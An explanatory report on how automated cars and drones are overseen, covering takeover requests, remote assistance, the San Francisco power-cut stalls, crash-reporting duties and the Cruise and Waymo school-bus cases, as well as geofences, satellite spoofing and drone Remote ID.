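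A takeover request is useless if the fallback user is asleep. The car therefore has to check for signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, and at least two must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise, the car gives a warning, followed by a takeover request within 15 seconds. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the checks could go 55 seconds or more before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the system would drive the car about 2 km in that time.

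### What takeover experiments have found

Most people in experiments respond to a takeover request in much less than ten seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. One meta-analysis they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 takeover cases, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

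In one of the tabulated experiments, heavy traffic delayed young drivers more than a phone conversation did. Those with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. During a phone conversation, the averages were 2.76 and 3.66 seconds. In another experiment, which used a less urgent situation, drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 if they were old.

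The slowest drivers matter more than the average, and they are slower than a symmetrical bell curve would suggest. The older readers' times had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. About 1 in 1,000 of them would need more than ten seconds if the times followed a normal curve, but about 1 in 80 would if they followed a lognormal curve, which has the long tail that researchers typically find. This is a rough extrapolation from one experiment, but it shows why a car must be able to stop without help.

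Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where participants know that a request to take over is coming. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment. Participants at Delft University of Technology sat in a fixed simulator and did an n-back task, comparing each new item with one shown a few steps earlier. A request came 30 to 60 seconds after automation began, when the car was seven seconds from a collision ahead. Each participant went through this nine times and then said how much more or less time they would have liked. This design gives researchers many comparable takeovers, but a driver who has watched films for an hour and has never seen a request may respond quite differently.

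Data from real cars are inconclusive. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so ordinary owners are likely to be slower.

A driver can respond quickly to a takeover request and still handle the car badly. Researchers measure the quality of a takeover by how hard drivers brake, how well they keep their lane and how close they come to a collision. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) cites an experiment in which heavy traffic brought drivers closer to collisions and led to more crashes. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) found in a simulator study, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings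 responded faster, but that spare mental capacity mattered more for how well they then drove. Natasha Merat and her colleagues at the University of Leeds reported in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

Regulation No. 157 partly allows for this. During a request, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. But a driver can look at the road without yet understanding why the car wants to hand over. A much earlier request would not necessarily help, because drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need and add a buffer. That seems sensible, but the car could get this prediction wrong too, and drivers would get less consistent warnings.

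### Supervisors who get no request

At Level 2, the driver has to notice problems without being asked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many drivers intervene without any takeover request. Researchers then have no request from which to measure response time, so the study measures the time from the driver's first action to the system's disengagement.

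*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, acknowledges that drivers can come to trust better systems and supervise them less closely. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, to warn a driver who disengages, and to stop if the warnings have no effect. It also notes that current monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but not paying attention.

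Drivers also adapt to the monitoring. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with the Autopilot assistance system for about a month. They learned to respond to attention reminders before these escalated, and over time they took their hands off the wheel sooner after the reminders stopped. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a record with few escalated alerts is not proof of attention. Such a record would show that drivers responded to the reminders, but little about whether they were watching the road.

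### Remote staff

A driverless taxi has no fallback user, so it sends difficult questions to remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer specific requests from the car but do not watch it continuously or steer it. The automated system can reject their advice. An event response team in the United States handles crashes and works with the emergency services. Only that team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). By contrast, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla told the senator its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

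Remote driving depends heavily on the delay in the connection. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 m, can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo gives its typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Delay matters less for advice to a stationary car, though a child can still step off the kerb before the answer arrives. If the connection fails, several companies have their cars stop, typically at the side of the road.

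All seven companies that Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office contrasts this with the case of a Waymo car that, according to federal investigators, illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car's ability to reject advice is a weak safeguard in such cases, because the car asks for help when its own perception is uncertain and may have no good reason to reject the answer.

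In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often staff intervene, so outsiders can only estimate how much work the staff can handle. If each request takes a minute, 70 people could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. But the staffing is adequate only if cars run into trouble at different times. If 1,500 requests arrived evenly over an hour, they would keep 25 people busy. If they all arrived at once, the last car would wait about 21 minutes, even if all 70 people were free when the requests came in.

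### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that Waymo's cars stopped mid-ride.

Waymo gives its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in roads that were already jammed. Waymo then suspended the service and told the cars to pull over.

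City officials described much worse disruption at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo apologised at the hearing and also blamed the surge in requests, so the two sides broadly agree on the cause. But its December account gives the number of signals crossed, not how many cars stalled. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had per car.

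Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars seem to have followed their design, but the design was part of the problem. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was still adapting them to a larger fleet. Many of the requests probably amounted to false alarms, since the cars already had a rule for dark signals.

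Waymo's main remedy is a software update that gives cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue by reducing unnecessary queries, but it moves the system towards the stricter monitor in the table above. A car that has misjudged a junction will also be less likely to send a query when it needs help.

The update would not deal with every cause of a fleet-wide stop. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot ask for help. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

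### Passengers, police and firefighters

When a car stops, the people in and around it need to know what is happening, as do remote staff. Passengers need to know whether it will move again, whether they can safely get out and how to reach a person. Drivers behind may see only hazard lights, which don't show whether the car will leave in ten seconds or stay for an hour.

Police officers and firefighters need to know who can move the car and how to stop it from driving off while they work around it. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders and runs a hotline for them. But during the power cut, the surge that delayed responses to the cars also delayed responses on the hotline, and officials said one took almost an hour. Both sides agreed at the hearing that the city's emergency crews were too often left to remove disabled cars. If the hotline had a separate team, routine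 requests from the cars would at least not hold up a fire crew.

Emergency services also have to be able to warn the fleet. San Francisco officials expect Waymo to obey emergency geofences, boundaries on a digital map that tell its cars to keep away from a fire or crash, and a California law, AB 1777, includes rules on them. A geofence can keep a moving car out of the way without anyone answering a phone, but someone still has to move a car that has already stalled inside the boundary.

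## Reporting crashes and malfunctions to the authorities

The main federal reporting order did not require Waymo to report the cars that stalled in the San Francisco power cut unless they were involved in a crash. Regulators collect reports to find faults that no single driver or police force would notice, such as one that appears once in Phoenix and twice in Atlanta. They can find such a fault only if the company knows about the events and the events meet the reporting criteria.

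Until 2021 NHTSA learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from journalists, police or companies that chose to tell it. It then ordered manufacturers and operators on a list to report them. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. The list had 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The order does not require car owners to report.

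### From a crash to a recall

A company on the list first has to decide whether an event is reportable. The event must be a sufficiently serious crash on a public road, with the automation engaged during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the car behind swerves and hits a cyclist. The taxi touched nobody, but its company has to report the crash because the braking may have contributed to it. If the car behind only taps the bumper of the stationary taxi, hurting nobody and doing $800 of damage, the company doesn't have to report it. It would have to if the repair was likely to cost more than $1,000, or if the taxi had rolled back into the other car.

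The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Under NHTSA's definition, notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. It must report a serious crash within five calendar days and a minor one by the 15th of the following month, so a company that receives notice of a minor crash on 1 July has until 15 August to report it.

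First reports are often incomplete. If the company later receives important new information about a serious crash, such as the severity of an injury, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month. However, it has no duty to look for that information, according to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

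NHTSA reads the reports, asks the company questions and may open a defect investigation. Separately, under recall law, a company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, and it must repair the vehicles free of charge. For automated driving, the repair is often a software update, which the cars can receive without a garage visit.

### Reporting duties compared

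European and UN rules call a reportable event an "occurrence", which need not be a crash. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) quotes its reporting clause in comments on the American order. The new UN Regulation No. 185 will apply to an ADS once it takes effect, and Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 already applies to fully automated vehicles in the European Union.

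| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, serious crashes | ADS or Level 2 engaged within 30 seconds of a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; for an ADS, also a tow-away | Five calendar days after notice | NHTSA, which publishes the data monthly with redactions |
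| US order, minor crashes | ADS only: damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | 15th of the following month | As above |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | A safety-critical occurrence with the system switched on at the time or within the previous 5 seconds | "As soon as practical" | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Critical and significant occurrences | None yet; the regulation is not in force | Approval authority |
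| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Collisions with an injury, an airbag deployment or substantial damage; other occurrences that the maker must remedy; a periodic review | Without delay for the collisions, one month for the other occurrences, yearly for the review | Approval authorities; notices of serious collisions also go to market surveillance authorities and the European Commission |
| California, operating data | Collisions, miles driven, hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles | Monthly or quarterly for regular operating data | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
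| California, police notices | A traffic violation that an officer observes | The company must respond within 72 hours | The officer sends the notice to the company |

The European yearly review requires the maker to show that the system performs on the road as it did in the assessment before approval. This gives the authority a reason to reopen the safety case even if there has been no serious crash. The American order has no similar review because NHTSA did not approve the system.

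### What California now counts

California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. Companies no longer have to report disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the system. These reports were hard to compare, and according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies now report a takeover only when a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably.

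A company still has to decide whether there was a malfunction. If every component worked but the software failed to recognise a cyclist, the company might conclude that there was no malfunction and leave the takeover out of its report. Such errors are among those a regulator most needs to know about, because the car's own fault detection is likely to miss them too.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to deploy driverless vehicles (Level 4 or Level 5) to submit a year's record of immobilisations, along with its test mileage, hard braking and federal crash reports. Immobilisations include stalls like those of the taxis that blocked San Francisco's junctions. An applicant with a Level 3 system submits system failures instead of immobilisations. The mileage requirement is a clear improvement on the federal order, since it lets the DMV calculate rates.

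California has also given the police a way to report driverless cars. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, officers who see a violation have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the same rules let the agency limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or operation in bad weather when safety requires it. Regulators are more likely to act on early reports if they can impose a limited restriction instead of having to choose between a warning and a complete ban.

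### What the federal reports have produced

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an automated driving system and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

One recall can cover thousands of vehicles, so the seven recalls can't be compared directly with the 1,304 alleged crashes. The two figures also cover different periods, since the recall count runs for about seven months longer. NHTSA has other sources, including complaints from owners, so some of the recalls might have happened without the order, but the order does give the agency information it can act on.

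The counts are much less useful for judging which cars are safe. Level 2 systems had 270 more reported crashes than ADSs, but this doesn't show that they are more dangerous. Millions of cars have Level 2 systems, while driverless fleets are far smaller and their operators also have to report much less serious crashes.

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. A company with 60 crashes in 20 million miles has a rate of 3 per million miles, while one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles has a higher rate, 10 per million, despite having fewer crashes. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add a mileage requirement to the order, which it describes as an "early-warning mechanism" and not a scorecard. It can ask for mileage during an investigation.

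Companies also differ in the share of their own crashes they learn about. A driverless fleet usually sends its operator detailed data immediately. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. If two makers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes, but one maker learns of 90 and the other of 30, the maker that monitors its cars more closely will appear to have three times as many.

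Manufacturers can be slow to learn of crashes involving their own systems, as Ford was with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted it. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed that programme to send crash data.

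Trends in crash counts are unreliable because the reporting thresholds have changed. Since June 2025, reports are no longer required for Level 2 crashes whose only trigger was a tow-away, or for minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. These changes would have lowered the counts even if the cars had kept crashing as before.

A company can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. Without the last two, an outside researcher may know that a taxi hit a cyclist but not how it happened or whether the taxi was on a road it was designed for. State officials see the same redacted version, because federal law prevents NHTSA from sharing the confidential items with them.

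The data also need a lot of cleaning. Before it could compare driverless cars with human drivers, IIHS (2026) had to exclude a quarter of the records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving or there was no crash. Most of the remaining crashes were too minor to compare with police-reported crashes. IIHS also found that some duplicate records contradicted each other and that the form did not distinguish remote workers who drive the car from those who only advise it.

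### How much companies should report

Carmakers want to report less. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to drop Level 2 systems from the order because the driver remains responsible and the systems are becoming standard equipment. Level 2 features were in about a quarter of 2021 models and available in roughly half of 2025 models. The group argues that an order covering so much of the market should have gone through the normal rulemaking process.

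The group also disputes NHTSA's estimate that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, at about two hours per report. Makers have to check every crash they hear about to find the reportable ones, and between 2018 and 2022 they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under an older reporting rule. Not all of those involved driver assistance, but spending only 15 minutes checking each one would add 4,500 hours, so the group is probably right that the official estimate is too low.

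That is a better argument for simplifying reports than for exempting Level 2. The group says NHTSA would still have owners' complaints and the older reports, but those sources did not alert NHTSA quickly to the problems that led to the order. NHTSA says Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, and it has kept the requirement.

The carmakers have a stronger case on minor damage. A scraped bumper can cost more than $1,000 to repair if it contains a laser scanner, so many trivial crashes exceed the reporting threshold. IIHS, which wants more data in most respects, also thinks there are too many of these reports and suggests a shorter form for them. This seems better than an exemption, because a series of harmless knocks may reveal a fault that could later injure someone.

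The carmakers also dispute the 30-second window. They want NHTSA to count a crash only if the system was on within the last 5 seconds, as in UN Regulation No. 171. That would exclude a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel eight seconds before impact because the car was drifting towards a barrier. Excluding such crashes would be a mistake, given how long drivers can take to steady their steering after a takeover. But the 30-second window also includes crashes in which a person had been driving normally for most of that time. IIHS sensibly proposes addressing both problems by keeping the window and recording what was engaged immediately before impact.

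Consumer Reports wants companies to report more. When NHTSA announced the amended order, it objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the order no longer required some reports and did little about companies that fail to report. In its 2026 comments, Consumer Reports proposed that any maker technically able to monitor its cars be required to find and report their crashes. It also wants accounts of crashes on public roads to be confidential rarely, if ever.

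NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source, not only from the car. This does not solve the Ford problem, because a maker that never looks at its data has no notice from any source until somebody calls. But the proposal ties the duty to what a maker's cars can transmit, so a maker could avoid it by building cars that transmit less. Requiring every Level 2 car to send a basic crash message would prevent this, but it would cost more and raise questions about privacy.

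NHTSA kept the order unchanged and left these arguments for a future regulation. On 31 July 2026 it said it was still developing the proposal for that regulation. The duties in the present order last until April 2028, three years from its issue. The order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office, which last approved it in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA was seeking to reinstate that approval.

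### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to get out of traffic after such an impact, so it set off towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

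Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged her, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The staff planned to play the video and let the officials see for themselves. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The version of the order then in force gave Cruise one day to report the crash and ten days to update the report.

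California's DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency and only later received the full video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. It estimated that without the change, a crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

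Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of the written report, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

| Authority | Result |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended the driverless permits in October 2023 |
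| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, with a corrective plan and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, with prosecution deferred |

The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. California could take the permits away because it had required them.

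A company could leave out the same fact under the current order. The company still describes the crash in free text, and NHTSA declined in 2026 to require independent verification, partly because it would delay the reports. That is reasonable for an early warning, but it means somebody has to obtain the video soon afterwards. A few fixed questions would also help, such as whether the vehicle moved again after the first impact. A company that falsely answered "no" could not later claim that it had expected officials to see the movement in a video.

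### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses but did not hit anyone, which exposed a different gap. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company does not have to report that its taxi drove past a bus while children were getting off unless the taxi hit something or contributed to a collision. Some commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to include near misses, but it refused because of the extra work for companies.

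Outsiders therefore found the problem. In September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing media coverage. In Austin, the school district had put cameras on its buses to catch human drivers, and these had been recording similar violations by Waymo taxis since the start of the school year. The district had counted 19 by 20 November.

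Waymo had updated its software by mid-November, but the district said at least five of the violations came after the company told it about changes meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined, and the district had no power to compel it.

In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing formally recorded the defect and the remedy, but it changed little on the road because the cars already had the new software. It also made Waymo answerable to NHTSA for whether the remedy worked.

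The violations continued, and the Austin total had passed 20 by January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation. One violation that month was the case in which a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off. A software update aimed at the car's decisions would not necessarily prevent that error. Waymo would also need to change what the worker can see, or have the car wait when its cameras suggest that the lights are flashing.

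California's police notices could bring such violations to a regulator's attention sooner, but they depend on an officer observing the violation.

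## Tracking location and identifying vehicles and drones

Regulators require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, because a drone 100 m overhead has no number plate that anyone can read and its pilot may be several streets away. Police can identify a driverless taxi by its plate. Car companies also collect their vehicles' positions, often in much greater detail.

Position data has four uses. A machine's software uses it to keep the machine inside a permitted area. The operator uses it to find the machine, such as a stalled taxi. Police and the public use it with an identifier to learn whose machine it is. Investigators use stored positions to reconstruct the machine's path afterwards. These uses require different data. Keeping a machine inside an area requires a new position several times a second, but the software doesn't have to store the positions or link them to a name.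 Finding a parked car requires a single position. Only reconstruction requires a history of positions, and most of the privacy problems come from companies that keep one without needing it.

### How a geofence works, and how it fails

A satellite navigation receiver times radio signals from at least four satellites. Each signal carries the time it was sent, so the delay gives the distance to that satellite. Three distances would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock, but its clock is cheap, so it uses the fourth satellite to work out the clock error. In the open, an ordinary receiver is accurate to within a few metres, but reflections from tall buildings can make it report the wrong street.

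The map boundary of a geofence is usually a polygon. To test whether a drone is inside, the software can draw a line outwards from the drone's position and count how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the drone is inside. The drone also has to start turning back before it reaches the boundary. Suppose it flies at 15 m/s and responds and brakes like the taxi in the school-bus example, which needed 45 m to stop. If its measured position may be wrong by 5 m, it must start braking 50 m before the boundary.

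A geofence prevents flights only if the drone's maker enforces it. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to block flights near American airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced the blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, although flying there can still be illegal.

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a small transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming. Spoofing means sending counterfeit signals that give the receiver a false position. In a 2012 test in New Mexico, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone so that its receiver showed it climbing. The autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over.

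Jamming is easier to detect than spoofing because the position disappears or becomes erratic. Software can catch crude spoofing by comparing the satellite position with motion sensor readings, since no drone can move 50 m in a tenth of a second. But an attacker can shift the position gradually, by half a metre per second, which looks much like ordinary sensor error and puts the drone 30 m off course after a minute.

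Robotaxis depend less on satellites because they also match laser scans and camera images to a detailed stored map. Map errors therefore matter more. In 2024 Waymo recalled 672 cars after one hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley, and the remedy included adding a road edge missing from the map.

| Use | Jamming | Spoofing | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying inside a permitted area | The machine must stop, land or rely on other sensors | It can cross the boundary while its software places it inside | It obeys the wrong boundary |
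| Finding the machine | The operator has only the last known position | The recovery crew goes to the wrong place | The crew follows a road that doesn't reach the machine |
| Identifying the machine | Its identity may still arrive, but without a usable position | Police search in the wrong place | Police misjudge whether it was in a restricted area |
| Reconstructing its path | The trace has a gap | The trace looks complete but is false | The path appears on the wrong road, though investigators can redraw it on a correct map |

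### What a drone broadcasts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, set the requirements for Remote ID in *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Pilots had to comply from 16 September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024 because add-on transmitters were scarce.

A pilot can comply by flying a drone with Remote ID built in, attaching a broadcast module to an older one, or flying without a signal inside an area that the FAA has recognised for this purpose. Schools, universities and model-flying groups can apply for such areas, where the pilot must keep the drone in sight.

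A built-in system sends an identifier, the drone's position, altitude and velocity, the control station's position and altitude, the time, and whether there is an emergency. It must send at least one message a second, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, and each position must be no more than a second old when sent. Positions must be within 100 feet (30 m) of the true position 95% of the time. Even if the reported position is exact, a drone flying at 20 m/s could be 40 m beyond it just before the next message arrives. An error of 30 m in the control station's position would still let someone find a pilot in an empty field, but not easily in a stadium car park, where a circle of that radius could contain a hundred cars.

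A drone with built-in Remote ID must test the system before each flight and must not be able to take off without broadcasting. If the signal fails in the air, the pilot has to land as soon as practicable, under the operating rules on eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. Add-on modules are weaker because they only have to warn the pilot of a fault, not prevent take-off, and because they send the take-off position instead of the control station's, as eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules* specifies. If the pilot walks 200 m after launching, the broadcast will still direct police to the take-off point.

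The European Union also requires a direct broadcast, but its signal identifies a person or company more directly. According to Imibo's *UAS Remote Identification*, an add-on module must send the operator's registration number and its own serial number. The module checks the registration details when the operator enters them and gives an error message if they are inconsistent. The EU text requires a "direct periodic broadcast" that existing mobile devices can receive, and leaves the interval between broadcasts to technical standards.

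Broadcast identification reaches only receivers within radio range. Network identification sends the drone's data over the internet to a service provider, and authorised users can look them up from anywhere. The FAA proposed to require both but dropped the network requirement from its final rule. A 2021 EU regulation, which has applied since January 2023, requires network identification in U-space, airspace that member states set aside for managed drone traffic.

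| | US, built-in | US, add-on module | EU, direct | EU, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Drone's serial number or a temporary session ID | Module's serial number | Operator's registration number and a serial number | Operator's registration number and drone's serial number |
| Person's location | Control station | Take-off point | Remote pilot or, failing that, take-off point | Remote pilot or take-off point |
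| Who can read it | Anyone in range with a suitable receiver | As for built-in | Anyone in range with a suitable receiver | Authorised users; the public sees only part |

Neither broadcast nor network identification of drones is clearly better. Broadcasting works without mobile coverage and creates no central archive of flights unless someone builds one. A network lets a control room follow a drone across a city, but it fails when the connection is lost, and whoever runs the network holds a record of everyone's flights.

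### Whether the police can use it

The American evidence on police use of Remote ID is discouraging, though it has improved a little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, contacted tribal, state and local police for its report *Drones* (2024) and found that they knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. An officer who receives a drone's serial number also needs access to the FAA's registry to identify the owner.

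By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface for such lookups. The Department of Homeland Security has an agreement to use it, but the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. Homeland Security had expected to finish its own Remote ID app for police by August 2025, and GAO still lists its recommendation on the app as open. GAO closed its recommendation that the FAA help local police use Remote ID after the FAA provided materials from a March 2026 conference presentation in Virginia. Those materials are weak evidence that a patrol officer in a small county can trace a drone. GAO's *Drones Take Flight, So Do Concerns About Safety* reports that locating the operator is still one of the biggest difficulties and that local police may lack the technology to read the signal.

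GAO's 2024 review did not measure how many drones broadcast the required signal. Compliance is probably high among new drones that cannot take off without broadcasting, and lower among older and home-built ones. The people the police most want to find also have the most reason to switch the signal off. An officer who sees a drone but receives no signal cannot tell whether the drone is breaking the rule, exempt from it or out of range.

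Remote ID signals can also be faked. The rule requires tamper resistance and error correction, but it doesn't require a digital signature to prove that a message came from the drone it identifies. Someone with a cheap transmitter could fill a receiver's screen with drones that don't exist, or send another owner's serial number. Remote ID is therefore good evidence for opening an inquiry, but poor evidence for deciding its outcome.

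### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Remote ID was meant partly to prepare for drones that fly out of their pilots' sight, such as delivery drones. Commercial operators told GAO that broadcasting was not enough for this because they need networked data about where other drones are. If a drone at 25 m/s and a light aircraft at 50 m/s approached head-on, and the drone's signal carried 1 km, the aircraft could receive it only 13 seconds before they met. The FAA expected companies to develop network identification voluntarily alongside the broadcast, but industry representatives told GAO there was little willingness to do so, citing practical problems such as interference.

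In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for routine flights of this kind, known as Part 108. It has told GAO that the final version will set out a path to networked data. President Trump had ordered a final rule by 1 February 2026, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, but a government shutdown and another round of comments delayed it. The White House's regulatory office has been reviewing the text since 10 July, and the legal deadline is 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until the rule takes effect, operators need case-by-case permission.

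The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rule. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones under Part 108 would generally have right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Exceptions cover take-off and landing at airports, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would have to avoid a drone that is very hard to see. This would give pilots a strong reason to fit transmitters, but it would put the duty to give way on the person least able to carry it out.

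### Orders to clear an area

Authorities can use position data to move a whole fleet of road vehicles. California's emergency response rules for driverless cars took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. During a building fire, for example, an official can send the company an emergency geofencing message, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* allows dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and medical crews, among others, to issue these messages. They can use any common means of communication and identify the place by address, junction or coordinates.

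This makes the rule easy to use in an emergency, but it leaves the company to interpret some messages. "Fire at Eighth and Mission" does not make clear whether the crew needs one block or four. The company has only two minutes, and in that time it must also check that the message is genuine, since a hoax could remove taxis from a whole neighbourhood.

California softened the duty while drafting it. Earlier wording prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency let them return. After commenters objected that this went further than the underlying state law, the California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) instead required companies to direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies. Under this wording, a company can meet its deadline while its cars are still in the area. If it sends the instruction at the two-minute limit to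 a car 500 m inside the area, travelling at 5 m/s, the car leaves after 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and a fire engine may have had to wait.

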